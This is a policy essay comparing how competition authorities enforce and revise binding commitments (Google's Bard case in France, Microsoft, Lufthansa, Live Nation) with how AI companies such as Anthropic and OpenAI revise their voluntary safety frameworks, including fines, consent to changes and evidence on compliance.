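### Bard: breaking an old promise with a new product

Google launched Bard, the AI chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in France on 13 July 2023, when the commitments had been binding for almost a year. They were not written with a chatbot in mind, but the authority found that Google had used Bard in ways that broke two of them.

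Google had trained PaLM 2, the language model behind Bard, on data that included material from the websites of publishers and news agencies. When a user asked about current events, Bard sent a query to Google's search engine and used the results to write its answer, a step called grounding. Google was already collecting training data while it negotiated the commitments, but it did not tell the authority, and it never told the publishers. The publishers were therefore negotiating over the use of their content without knowing about an important new use. The authority held that this breached the transparency required by Commitment 1.

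The other breach concerned publishers that wanted to keep their articles out of Bard. A publisher can add instructions to its website that block Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages. Until late September 2023 there was no separate instruction for Bard, so publishers that blocked the crawler also removed their articles from Google's search results. They would then lose the display they were negotiating to be paid for. Commitment 6 required Google to keep those negotiations separate from its other dealings with publishers, and the authority found that Google had linked them.

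On 28 September Google introduced a separate opt-out called Google-Extended. When investigators tested it on 10 October, two sites belonging to the French broadcaster TF1 had opted out, but Bard still gave a detailed summary of TF1's news and named those sites as its sources. Google had told the authority that an opt-out would prevent this.

The authority did not decide whether an AI company has to pay publishers for using their articles, because the law on that question was unsettled. Its reasoning on Bard might also have met more resistance in court, but by settling, Google gave up the chance to contest it. Google could have argued that the negotiations excluded Bard, since they covered only products that existed when a publisher requested negotiations, unless the publisher asked otherwise.

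The case complicates the advice to write promises as precisely as possible. A commitment that listed every Google product in 2022 would have missed Bard, but the general duties to be transparent and to keep negotiations separate covered it. French authorities check first whether a company has kept to the letter of a commitment, then whether it has respected the concerns behind it. AI pledges also need to cover unforeseen cases, because companies keep producing models with new abilities. A good pledge would combine precise tests for known dangers with a general duty not to defeat its purpose, and would name who decides whether a company has breached that duty.

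### When a breach pays

Fines are meant to make breaking commitments unprofitable. Bruegel's *Microsoft fined for non-compliance* argued that the whole settlement procedure loses credibility if a company that breaks its commitments runs little risk of a significant cost.

Let B be what the company gains from a breach, p the probability that the authority detects and punishes it, and F the fine. A company that cares only about money gains from breaking its promise if

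B > p × F

B includes only the gains the company keeps. If it saves €100 million by underpaying publishers but later has to pay them in full, it gains only the use of that money in the meantime.

The two fines look rather different when set against the companies' size:

| | Microsoft, 2013 | Google in France, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €561 million | €250 million |
| Worldwide turnover | About €55 billion | €268.6 billion |
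| Fine as a share of turnover | 1.02% | 0.09% |
| Legal maximum, at 10% of turnover | About €5.5 billion | €26.86 billion |
| Fine as a share of the maximum | About 10% | 0.9% |
| Length of the breach | 14 months | Over 14 months |
| Time in which the company takes in as much as the fine | Nearly 4 days | About 8 hours |

Relative to turnover, Microsoft's fine was about eleven times as large as Google's, although Microsoft had forgotten to show one screen and Google had broken four commitments and obstructed its trustee. This was partly because Microsoft's promise covered all of Europe while Google's concerned publishers in France, and partly because Google had settled. But the French authority had already fined Google twice as much in the same dispute less than three years earlier.

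A fine doesn't have to be a large share of turnover to work, but it does have to outweigh what the company gains by breaking its commitment. Insurance Journal's *EU Fines Microsoft $731 Million for Breaking Browser Choice Promise* (2013) reports that analysts thought the potential fine far exceeded anything Microsoft could have earned by leaving out the browser choice screen. Microsoft had a strong financial reason to comply and failed through carelessness.

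Fines can make companies more careful. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance of dropping a promised safeguard by accident, and could reduce that to 1 per cent by spending €1 million on tests. If the authority detects half of all such failures and fines the company €561 million for each one it detects, the tests reduce the expected fine by 0.04 × 0.5 × €561 million, or about €11 million, so the company should run them. Without a fine, it would run them only if it valued the safeguard for some other reason. Microsoft's board also cut the bonus of its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, which gave him a personal reason to prevent such failures.

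Google's incentives are harder to judge because the public version of the decision conceals how much the publishers should have received. The fine was about €17 million for each month of the breach. If Google had been certain of being caught, the breach would have been profitable only if it gained more than that each month. With a 50% chance of being caught, it would have needed to gain more than about €8.5 million a month. Google may also have sincerely disagreed about what it owed. Still, the earlier fine of €500 million did not stop it from breaking its commitments, so fines of this size may not deter a company as large as Google.

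### The same test for an AI pledge

Imagine an AI company with a turnover of €50 billion that has promised to finish certain safety tests before releasing a model. It could earn an extra €1 billion by skipping them and releasing the model six weeks early. These figures are invented, but they show what different penalties would achieve:

| Penalty | Fine | Chance of punishment needed to make the breach unprofitable |
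|---|---|---|
| The EU maximum of 10% of turnover | €5 billion | More than 20% |
| The same share of turnover as Microsoft paid | €510 million | Even certain punishment would be too little |
| The same share as Google paid in France | About €47 million | Even certain punishment would be too little |
| The September 2026 accord | None | No chance is high enough |

Monitoring and fines can partly replace each other. An authority willing to impose the maximum fine could deter this company even if it caught only a quarter of breaches. If it fined at the rate Microsoft paid, the company would be almost €500 million better off breaking its promise, even if the authority caught every breach. An authority should therefore be willing to set fines much closer to the maximum when a company has a lot to gain from a breach.

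Since the accord has no fine, p × F is zero, and any gain makes a breach profitable. Its signatories may still keep it, because a company caught lying about safety could lose customers and staff, and Congress might respond with a harsher law. Some existing laws may also punish a broken pledge. But reputation protects the public only if the public finds out about a breach, and the companies have not promised to publish what their auditors tell them. A signatory might also worry less about its reputation if its rivals were breaking the same promise.

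### Harm that a fine cannot repair

A fine can come many months after a breach. The Commission fined Microsoft about nine months after receiving the complaint, and Google was fined for its breaches nearly 20 months after its commitments took effect. Publishers waited a long time, but Google could at least make them better offers afterwards.

Some effects of a breach cannot be reversed in that way. Google told the French authority that opting out of Bard worked only for the future, because it could not remove a site's contribution from a model it had already trained. The fine did not change this, but the publishers' loss was fairly minor compared with what could happen if an AI company broke a promise to secure its model weights. A fine could not recover every copy of stolen weights or undo an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped someone build.

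The threat of a fine can still prevent such harm by changing what a company does beforehand, but the harm could be far larger than the largest fine. If a breach risked €500 billion of damage, a company facing a fine of at most €5 billion would have reason to take risks that nobody else would accept. The threat also works poorly on a company that believes its model is safe, because that company doesn't expect anything to go wrong.

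An authority therefore has to punish a company for breaking a safeguard without waiting for the damage. Competition law allows this because the promise itself is binding. The French authority did not have to calculate what each publisher had lost, and the Commission could fine Microsoft without proving that the original tying of its browser was illegal. Similarly, an AI company could face a penalty for releasing a model without the tests it had promised, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

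The French rule on missing evidence could also apply before a release. If an auditor could not verify a promised safeguard because the company had withheld the evidence, the company would have to treat the safeguard as failed and hold back the model. It would then lose money every week it delayed its answers, whereas under the accord it might gain from delay. Companies could fairly object that a slow auditor might block a safe model. The auditor would need a deadline, and the rule should apply only when the company was responsible for the missing evidence, as in France. The rule would also require a promise to hold back a model, which the accord does not contain.

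## Who may change or end a commitment

A promise to hold back a model is of little use if the company can delete it the week before it applies. In the EU, a company cannot change a binding antitrust commitment on its own, and must keep it until it expires or the Commission releases the company from it. By contrast, an AI company can usually change its safety framework whenever its own leadership agrees.

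### Reopening an EU commitment decision

Article 9(2) of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission reopen a case if the facts on which it based its decision have changed materially, if the company has broken its commitments, or if the parties gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information (quoted in Lugard and Möllmann, 2013, *The European Commission's Practice Under Article 9 Regulation 1/2003*). The Commission can act on its own initiative or on request, and rivals and complainants can presumably make that request too, according to Mondaq.

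Of the three grounds, only a change in the facts helps a company that wants to be released from its commitment. The other two protect the Commission. Without them, a company could use false figures to get a lenient deal and then keep it.

The Commission can also set an end date for commitments. It made those of IACS, an association of ship classification societies, binding for five years, as Derenne noted in *Round up of key developments*. With a fixed term, the company and everyone else know how long the promise is binding.

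A company may also ask the Commission to end its commitments early. E.ON, a German energy company, used to book most of the space on Germany's gas pipelines, which left rivals with little room to bring in gas. In 2010 it promised to cut its long-term bookings, under commitments that ran to April 2021. By 2016 E.ON was booking well below the ceiling of 54 per cent of total capacity, according to Natural Gas World, and it asked the Commission to look at the market again. The Commission released E.ON almost five years early after finding plenty of free capacity and a general shift towards short-term bookings, according to EuropaWire's *EU Commission released E.ON from commitments to reduce long-term bookings* (2016).

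That case was easy because the promise no longer seemed to constrain E.ON much. The decision is harder when a company wants to escape a promise that still costs it money.

### Lufthansa asks for a waiver

The Commission refused such a request from Lufthansa on 25 July 2016, the day before it announced E.ON's release. Lufthansa had made its commitments to get a merger approved. Merger commitments come under a different regulation, so the rules for changing Lufthansa's were in their own review clauses.

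In 2005 the Commission allowed Lufthansa to buy the airline Swiss. On the Zurich–Stockholm route, Swiss's only competitor was SAS, and on Zurich–Warsaw it was LOT. Both were Lufthansa's partners, and the Commission thought they would have little reason to compete with Swiss after the merger. Lufthansa and Swiss therefore promised that whenever they cut a published fare on a comparable route, they would cut fares on these two routes by the same percentage. The promise had no end date, but it would lapse if a new airline started flying the routes.

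One review clause let the Commission waive the commitments in exceptional circumstances or after a radical change in the market. Another covered long-term market changes and required the Commission to grant a waiver if Lufthansa's contracts with its partners had changed enough to remove the original concern.

Lufthansa asked to drop the fare promise in November 2013, citing the end of its joint venture with SAS that June. It also argued that Swiss competed with SAS and LOT, and that the Commission no longer counted alliance partners this way when reviewing airline mergers. The monitoring trustee agreed that the end of the joint venture was a substantial change. In March 2015 the Commission offered to waive the promise if Lufthansa changed the agreements under which Swiss and the two partners sold seats on each other's flights. Lufthansa declined, and the Commission eventually rejected the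 request.

Lufthansa was the first company to challenge the Commission's refusal to waive commitments in the EU General Court, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court annuls the Commission rejection of Lufthansa's request*. In *Deutsche Lufthansa v Commission* (2018), the court divided the burden of proof. The company must show that it meets the conditions for a waiver, and the passage of time alone is not enough. The Commission need not review old commitments unprompted, but once the company produces good evidence, the Commission has to show what is wrong with it and investigate if necessary.

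The Commission had not done that for the Stockholm route. It had not properly analysed whether the seat-selling agreement reduced competition or weighed the trustee's opinion. It had also dismissed the end of the joint venture because a wider alliance agreement with SAS remained in force, although Lufthansa had offered to end that agreement too. The Court annulled the refusal for Stockholm and upheld it for Warsaw, where Lufthansa's contracts with LOT had not changed.

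Lufthansa won, but it was still bound by the promise because the Commission only had to re-examine its request. The judgment came four and a half years after the request. A promise that is this hard to end gives passengers strong assurance if it is a good one, but the Court was not sure this one was. It observed that forced fare cuts might deter other airlines from entering the routes, so the promise could prolong the problem it was supposed to address.

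### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company cannot put the required safeguards in place in time. The October 2024 revision loosened several details but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

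Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version compared here, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own, now include the demand that developers make a strong argument that their models will not cause a catastrophe.

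It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

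Neither covers the case in which a careless rival is close behind, when an outsider would most want to know what Anthropic will do. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one stops to improve its safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

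The Commission would probably find that concession awkward. A company asking for release under Article 9(2) has to point to facts that have changed, but Anthropic mainly argues that they might. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a company needs its plan before the crisis. But it could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation, describing the evidence it would need before using it.

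The revision also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a sufficiently capable model and leaves out important information. An outsider can check these new promises more easily than the old one, but they require Anthropic to explain its decisions, whereas the old one limited what it could decide.

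In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic says in the policy that it always intended a "living document". Both sides have a point, since Anthropic never said the policy was permanent, but people had relied on its promise to pause as more than a description of its current plans.

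The procedure for changing the policy is simple. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the board's members. Anthropic must publish the new version and a record of what changed, but it can do so on the day the change takes effect.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

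OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed the medium rating. Under it, OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability in biology, for example, once it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

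The new version also covers what happens if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, on four conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

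Critics objected to the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions make it stricter than an unconditional right to match competitors' weaker safeguards, and the duty to admit the change is valuable. But safeguards "more protective than the rival's" can still be very weak if the rival has almost none. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet once the rival has made the world more dangerous. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met all four conditions.

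Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It revised the framework again that September. If each company's promise depends on what its competitors do, the least careful developer can weaken all the promises.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reached the higher "Critical" level, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was still rewriting the framework, although its model Astra might already have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

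OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, when it had new security requirements in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, as defined in 2025, and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

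OpenAI accepted a real setback when it stopped the training, which suggests that voluntary frameworks can restrain a company. But OpenAI set the new requirements, judged that it had met them and restarted the training, and its framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the smaller-scale work broke its promise to halt, because that depends on when OpenAI had specified its safeguards.

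### Should a framework be easy to change?

Some early promises were bad guesses. Anthropic promised full tests every three months, then found that the schedule pushed its teams to test often when they needed time to improve the tests. It also planned to tighten safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own, but later concluded that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify tighter safeguards. A company that could not correct such mistakes would waste effort it could have put into better safeguards, and Lufthansa's fares show that a poor promise can do damage for years.

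The argument that a lone developer's pause would achieve little is weaker. The claim may well be true, but every developer can make it, and the more of them do, the less reason any has to stop. It is also most persuasive when stopping is expensive, which is when the public most needs the promise.

Easy revision can also make a penalty ineffective. In the earlier example, an AI company gained €1 billion by skipping promised tests and releasing a model six weeks early. A 50 per cent chance of a €5 billion fine would deter it. But if the company can delete the promise the day before the release, at a cost of €200 million in lost trust, it will do so, pay no fine and come out €800 million ahead. In general, a company that cares only about money keeps its promise if the gain from abandoning it is smaller than both the expected fine and the cost of revision. If revision costs less than the gain,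 a higher fine will not make the company keep its promise.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company changed a commitment to correct it or to escape it. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, explaining that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is plausible, since a dramatic acceleration in the pace of progress is hard to define. But the threshold involves a doubling of the overall rate of progress, and METR's November estimate for well-specified tasks was already about that high. A company that redefines a threshold as it approaches it may have good scientific reasons, but it should not be the only judge of whether it does.

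### Notice, reasons and consent

A middle course would let a company tighten its safeguards at any time, but loosen them only with written reasons, the consent of someone outside the company, and public notice of, for example, 60 days. That much notice would make it pointless to rewrite a promise in order to release a model six weeks early, unless the company had planned the change well ahead.

Applied to the changes above, the rule might have worked like this:

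| Change | What the outside body could have done |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024: full tests less often | Agreed, and asked for evidence later that the tests had improved |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no general promise to pause | Refused for now, or agreed to a narrow exception for a careless rival close behind |
| OpenAI, 2025: clause on rivals | Accepted the clause, but insisted on confirming the facts each time OpenAI used it |
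| OpenAI, August 2026: new requirements for Critical models | Approved the requirements before the largest training run restarted |

The *Lufthansa* judgment supplies a sensible burden of proof, under which the company would have to show what had changed and the outside body would have to answer its evidence. The Court also rejected a purely formal reading of the review clause, because that reading would have let Lufthansa swap its old partnership agreements for new ones with the same effect. An outside body should also watch for a company that replaces a specific safeguard with a vaguer one and describes the change as a clarification.

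Speed is the main difficulty. The Commission took nearly three years to refuse Lufthansa's request, and the British authority took about four months from consultation to decision to release Google from its Privacy Sandbox commitments, even though nobody needed them any longer. AI companies could not wait that long. The outside body would need a deadline, perhaps the same 60 days, and enough access beforehand to understand the models. It might also be too cautious, because people would blame it for an accident but not for a delay.

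It is hard to say who should decide whether a company may change or end a commitment. Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto by changing a few words, and the trust already approves the company's choice of outside reviewers. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. METR has the expertise but depends on companies for access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has official standing, but its judgment could shift with the administration.

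Whoever must consent to changes, the company must not be able to abolish the consent rule first and then loosen the safeguards. The rule therefore has to cover changes to itself, and the company should put it in a contract that it cannot end alone. California's power to fine a company for departing from its published framework would not solve this problem, because a company could rewrite the framework first and then loosen its safeguards without departing from it.

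## How often commitments were kept and whether they worked

Even when a company cannot rewrite its promise, keeping it may achieve nothing. In the 2004 case against Microsoft, the Commission also ordered the company to offer a version of Windows without its media player, to give rival players a fairer chance. Microsoft complied, but it could charge the same price for both versions, and hardly anybody wanted the one without the player.

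Judging a commitment requires checking both its implementation (whether the company did what the text required) and its effectiveness (whether this achieved the authority's aim, such as letting rivals compete). The two answers will be the same if the aim is only to stop a particular practice. But if the aim is to change a market or make a dangerous technology safer, a company can do everything it promised and change very little.

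### The Commission's 2025 study

Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether companies had carried out antitrust remedies and whether the remedies had worked, in a study for the European Commission titled *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*. The study, which also counted how often companies appointed monitoring trustees, covers all 108 non-cartel antitrust decisions the Commission adopted from early 2003 to the end of 2022, made up of 57 prohibition decisions and 51 commitment decisions. Only 12 of the prohibition decisions contained a remedy more specific than an order to stop.

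The researchers studied twelve cases in depth, five prohibition decisions and seven commitment decisions. According to Wolters Kluwer, they had little choice among the prohibition decisions, because only seven remained after they excluded those that courts had annulled or were still reviewing. They had 49 commitment decisions to choose from, which they ranked by signs of importance, such as length and number of downloads. They then made sure that the sample covered different years, concerns and types of remedy.

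For each case, the researchers read the official documents and questioned the Commission's case team, the companies bound by the decision and other firms in the market. *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025) reports 60 of these interviews, some in writing, and 17 more with scholars, practitioners and officials about remedies in general. The ratings are qualitative judgments because a statistical analysis would have limited the researchers to far fewer cases.

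Arenas also lists the result for each case. There are thirteen remedies because the team rated two in the Microsoft case:

| Remedy | Year | Imposed or offered | Fully implemented? | Fully effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: offer Windows without the media player | 2004 | Imposed | Yes | No effect |
| Microsoft: give rivals technical information | 2004 | Imposed | Partly | Partly |
| Mastercard: limit fees between banks | 2007 | Imposed | No | No effect |
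| Rambus: cap patent royalties | 2009 | Offered | Yes | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia: release airport slots | 2010 | Offered | Partly | Partly |
| ENI: sell part of its gas business | 2010 | Offered | Yes | Partly |
| E-book companies: change their contracts | 2012 | Offered | Yes | Partly |
| Deutsche Bahn: give rivals access to infrastructure | 2013 | Offered | Yes | Yes |
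| Motorola: remove contract clauses | 2014 | Imposed | Yes | Yes |
| ARA: sell part of its business | 2016 | Imposed | Yes | Yes |
| AB InBev: label products in several languages | 2019 | Imposed | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom: remove contract clauses | 2020 | Offered | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aspen: cap drug prices | 2021 | Offered | Yes | Yes |

Excluding Broadcom, companies fully implemented nine of the twelve remedies, but only five remedies were fully effective. Another five partly achieved their aim. Kar, Dewald and Noelanders (2025) write in *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* that fewer than half were effective, which is true only if the partly effective remedies are not counted.

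Companies fully implemented five of the six commitments they offered, compared with four of the six remedies the Commission imposed. But only two of the commitments were fully effective, compared with three of the imposed remedies. None of the commitments failed completely, while two of the imposed remedies did. Companies seem somewhat more likely to carry out measures they have agreed to, but those measures may not go far enough.

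The Commission suspected Rambus of hiding its patents while an industry body wrote a technical standard that relied on them, and of then charging too much for licences. Rambus promised to cap its royalties and did so. But Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?* reports that prices fell less than expected because the market had already adapted to the old ones. It also reports that commitment cases took about 26 months on average, compared with about 45 for prohibition cases. Even 26 months would be slow for AI, where a company may replace its best model several times in two years.

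### How much can twelve remedies show?

The researchers chose prominent cases, so the twelve rated remedies are not a random sample. Even if they were, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 72 per cent. Commitments and imposed remedies differ by only one remedy on each measure, which could easily be chance.

Selection may also make negotiated remedies look better than imposed ones. If a company finds the Commission's demands unacceptable, the talks fail and the case may end in a prohibition decision. The companies with the most reason to resist a remedy are therefore more likely to have one imposed on them, and we would expect them to implement it less well even if negotiation made no difference.

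However, the study left out Google's shopping and Android cases because they were still in court. The remedies in those cases were among the most bitterly contested the Commission has imposed, and including them might have made imposed remedies look worse.

Sciaudone and colleagues found that purely behavioural remedies were the least likely to be fully implemented and fully effective. This finding is especially relevant to AI pledges, which are nearly all promises about behaviour. *Fixing the fix?* makes the stronger claim that structural remedies were always implemented and generally effective, but the sample included only two, and one of them achieved only part of its aim.

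The case list gives weaker support for this conclusion than either summary suggests. Companies fully implemented six of the eight purely behavioural remedies that received a rating and three of the four that included a structural element, the same proportion. Three of the eight behavioural remedies were fully effective, compared with two of the other four, so one more behavioural success would have erased the difference. The two remedies that failed completely were behavioural, but they were also imposed rather than offered as commitments. Among the commitments, the purely behavioural ones did no worse than the rest.

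The year of the decision separates good results from bad much more cleanly. None of the seven remedies from before 2013 was fully effective, while all five rated remedies since then were. The researchers think the Commission got better at designing remedies, which is plausible. It may also have had easier problems to solve, since making a brewer change its labels is simpler than opening up the market for server software. But if authorities can learn to write better behavioural remedies, later AI pledges could work better than the early ones did.

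The Broadcom case shows how a promise can escape judgment altogether. The chipmaker formally complied, but it had no monitoring trustee, and all the main companies in its market refused to tell the researchers whether the commitments had made any difference. The study recommends that the Commission appoint trustees by default. One member of the team, Thomas Hoehn, works as a trustee himself, so that advice is not wholly disinterested, but Broadcom is a fair argument for it. (Hoehn took no part in evaluating the Microsoft and Mastercard cases, on which he or his colleagues had worked.)

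### What the merger reviews add

Competition authorities have studied merger remedies for longer. Most of these remedies require a company to sell part of its business to keep a market competitive, so they are less like AI pledges than behavioural commitments are. But there are more merger remedies to study, and the reviews show that a simple measure of success can easily mislead.

*Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 96 remedies from 40 decisions that the European Commission took between 1996 and 2000. Commission staff wrote the study and held 145 interviews with sellers, buyers and trustees. They set aside 11 remedies because the market would have stayed competitive without them. Of the other 85, they rated 57 per cent effective, 24 per cent partly effective and 7 per cent ineffective, and could not reach a conclusion about the remaining 12 per cent.

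Three to five years after companies sold these businesses, 94 per cent were still operating. That survival rate overstates the policy's success, because many of the businesses had not become strong competitors. In 57 per cent of the 30 cases where the researchers could compare market shares, the business that the company sold did worse than the one it kept.

The promises in that study most like behavioural commitments were promises to give other firms access to a network, a technology or a group of customers. Only two of the five that the researchers could rate were effective. In one of the others, a company released its suppliers from an exclusive contract, but few of them took advantage of this.

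The researchers' decision to exclude unnecessary remedies is also worth copying. If an AI company puts a filter on a model that could never have helped anyone build a weapon, the filter will look like a success when no attack follows. To judge a safeguard, an evaluator needs to know what the model could have done without it.

The US results were better. In its review of merger remedies from 2006 to 2012, the FTC (2017) found that every sale of an ongoing business had succeeded, as had most sales of more limited packages of assets. Remedies in mergers between companies at different stages of production, which often rely on promises about behaviour, also achieved their goals. This counts in favour of behavioural promises, although the FTC, like the Commission in 2005, was evaluating its own remedies.

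### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

None of these studies followed one behavioural promise for much more than a decade. The US consent decree on concert tickets has lasted that long, and its record is poor.

In 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, the dominant ticket seller. Venues need concerts, so the department worried that Live Nation would use its control of tours to make venues use Ticketmaster. A consent decree prohibited Live Nation from retaliating against venues that switched to a competitor (Los Angeles Times, *Live Nation settles with Justice Department, avoiding skirmish over ticketing practices*, 2019). It also required Ticketmaster to license its ticketing software to competitors (IQ Magazine, *Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree extended*). The terms were due to expire in 2020.

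The ban on retaliation was hard to police. A promoter has to leave most venues off each tour. If an arena drops Ticketmaster and a popular singer then plays in another city, Live Nation can say that the other city offered a better date or a bigger crowd. An investigator would need an internal message or a witness to prove otherwise, and an arena that depends on Live Nation for its concerts has good reason to keep quiet.

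In December 2019 the Department of Justice announced that it would ask the court to clarify and extend the decree. Its later *Motion to Modify Final Judgment and Enter Amended Final Judgment* alleges that the two companies had repeatedly violated the decree since at least 2012, and notes that they denied it. The two sides settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. If it was true, the violations had gone on for about seven years.

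The settlement kept the main terms of the Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree in force until the end of 2025, clarified what they required and strengthened the rules on compliance. From 2020, the decree provided for an independent monitor and an automatic penalty of $1 million for each violation (Legrand, 2020, *US DoJ extends Live Nation-Ticketmaster consent decree*).

The fine may have been too small. If keeping an arena on Ticketmaster earned Live Nation a hypothetical $3 million over a contract, a threat that kept the arena would be profitable even if the company were certain to be fined.

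In May 2024, with the extended decree still in force, the department and a large group of states sued Live Nation for illegal monopolisation. The trial began in March 2026. The department settled after a week, but 33 states and the District of Columbia continued. They won on every claim on 15 April, according to Paul, Weiss' *Live Nation/Ticketmaster Antitrust Verdict*. The jury found that Ticketmaster had unlawfully monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had required artists who wanted to play in its large amphitheatres to use its promotion services.

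The jury also found that Ticketmaster had overcharged customers in 22 states by $1.72 per ticket. Fortune's *Robbing them blind, baby* (2026) calculated that the finding alone could cost the companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Live Nation would have had to violate the decree hundreds of times to owe as much in automatic penalties.

The jury applied the general law on monopolies, so its verdict does not establish that Live Nation broke the decree. The company may have complied and still dominated the market by other means. Ticketing might also have been worse without the decree. But even if Live Nation complied, the decree did not achieve its aim of keeping ticketing competitive, since the jury found an illegal monopoly there sixteen years after the merger.

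*Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that, as of 24 November, Live Nation had asked Judge Arun Subramanian to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. If the verdict survives, a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, and the states will ask the judge to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. The company plans to appeal, so a break-up could take until 2028 or later.

The Justice Department's own settlement would instead extend the ban on retaliation for another eight years and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. It also contains some new terms:

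- Ticketmaster's main service fee could not exceed 15 per cent at amphitheatres that Live Nation owns.
- Outside promoters at those amphitheatres could sell up to half of their tickets through rival services.
- New exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years.
- Live Nation would have to give up 13 venues.

The department argues that the deal would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. That is a serious argument because the appeals may take a long time. The National Independent Venue Association replied that the deal leaves Live Nation's main source of leverage intact. The new terms are easier to check than a ban on retaliation, since anyone can read a fee or the length of a contract. But the department also proposes to extend a promise that it once accused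 the company of breaking for seven years.

Judge Subramanian must still decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. In October Live Nation disclosed that it had been in contact with the White House before the deal, including a February call between President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. The states want the judge to look into those talks. The contacts matter to anyone relying on a negotiated promise, because the government that makes the deal must also be willing to enforce it, but they do not prove that anything improper happened.

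### Did AI companies keep their 2023 pledges?

Nobody has studied AI pledges the way the Commission's researchers studied antitrust remedies, with interviews inside the companies and a separate rating for results. The most detailed attempt covers the eight promises that seven companies first made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

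Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents that each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question if its documents contained enough evidence that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises.

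OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 for those that joined in September.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average score as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure matches the individual scores. Eleven companies scored zero, three scored two points out of three, and the other two can only have scored one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17 per cent.

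Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the September 2026 accord, were among the companies that scored zero for weight security. These zeros are not all comparable, because some of the sixteen companies mostly build products on other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future pledges to each company's role.

High scores can also overstate what companies did. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, the best result for any promise. Eight of the sixteen made no models that produce audio or images, so they got full marks without doing anything. The other eight still averaged 84 per cent. Every company also got a point for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because all sixteen belonged to the same government consortium. Only seven could point to a forum where companies actually shared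 information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

### Disclosure and conduct

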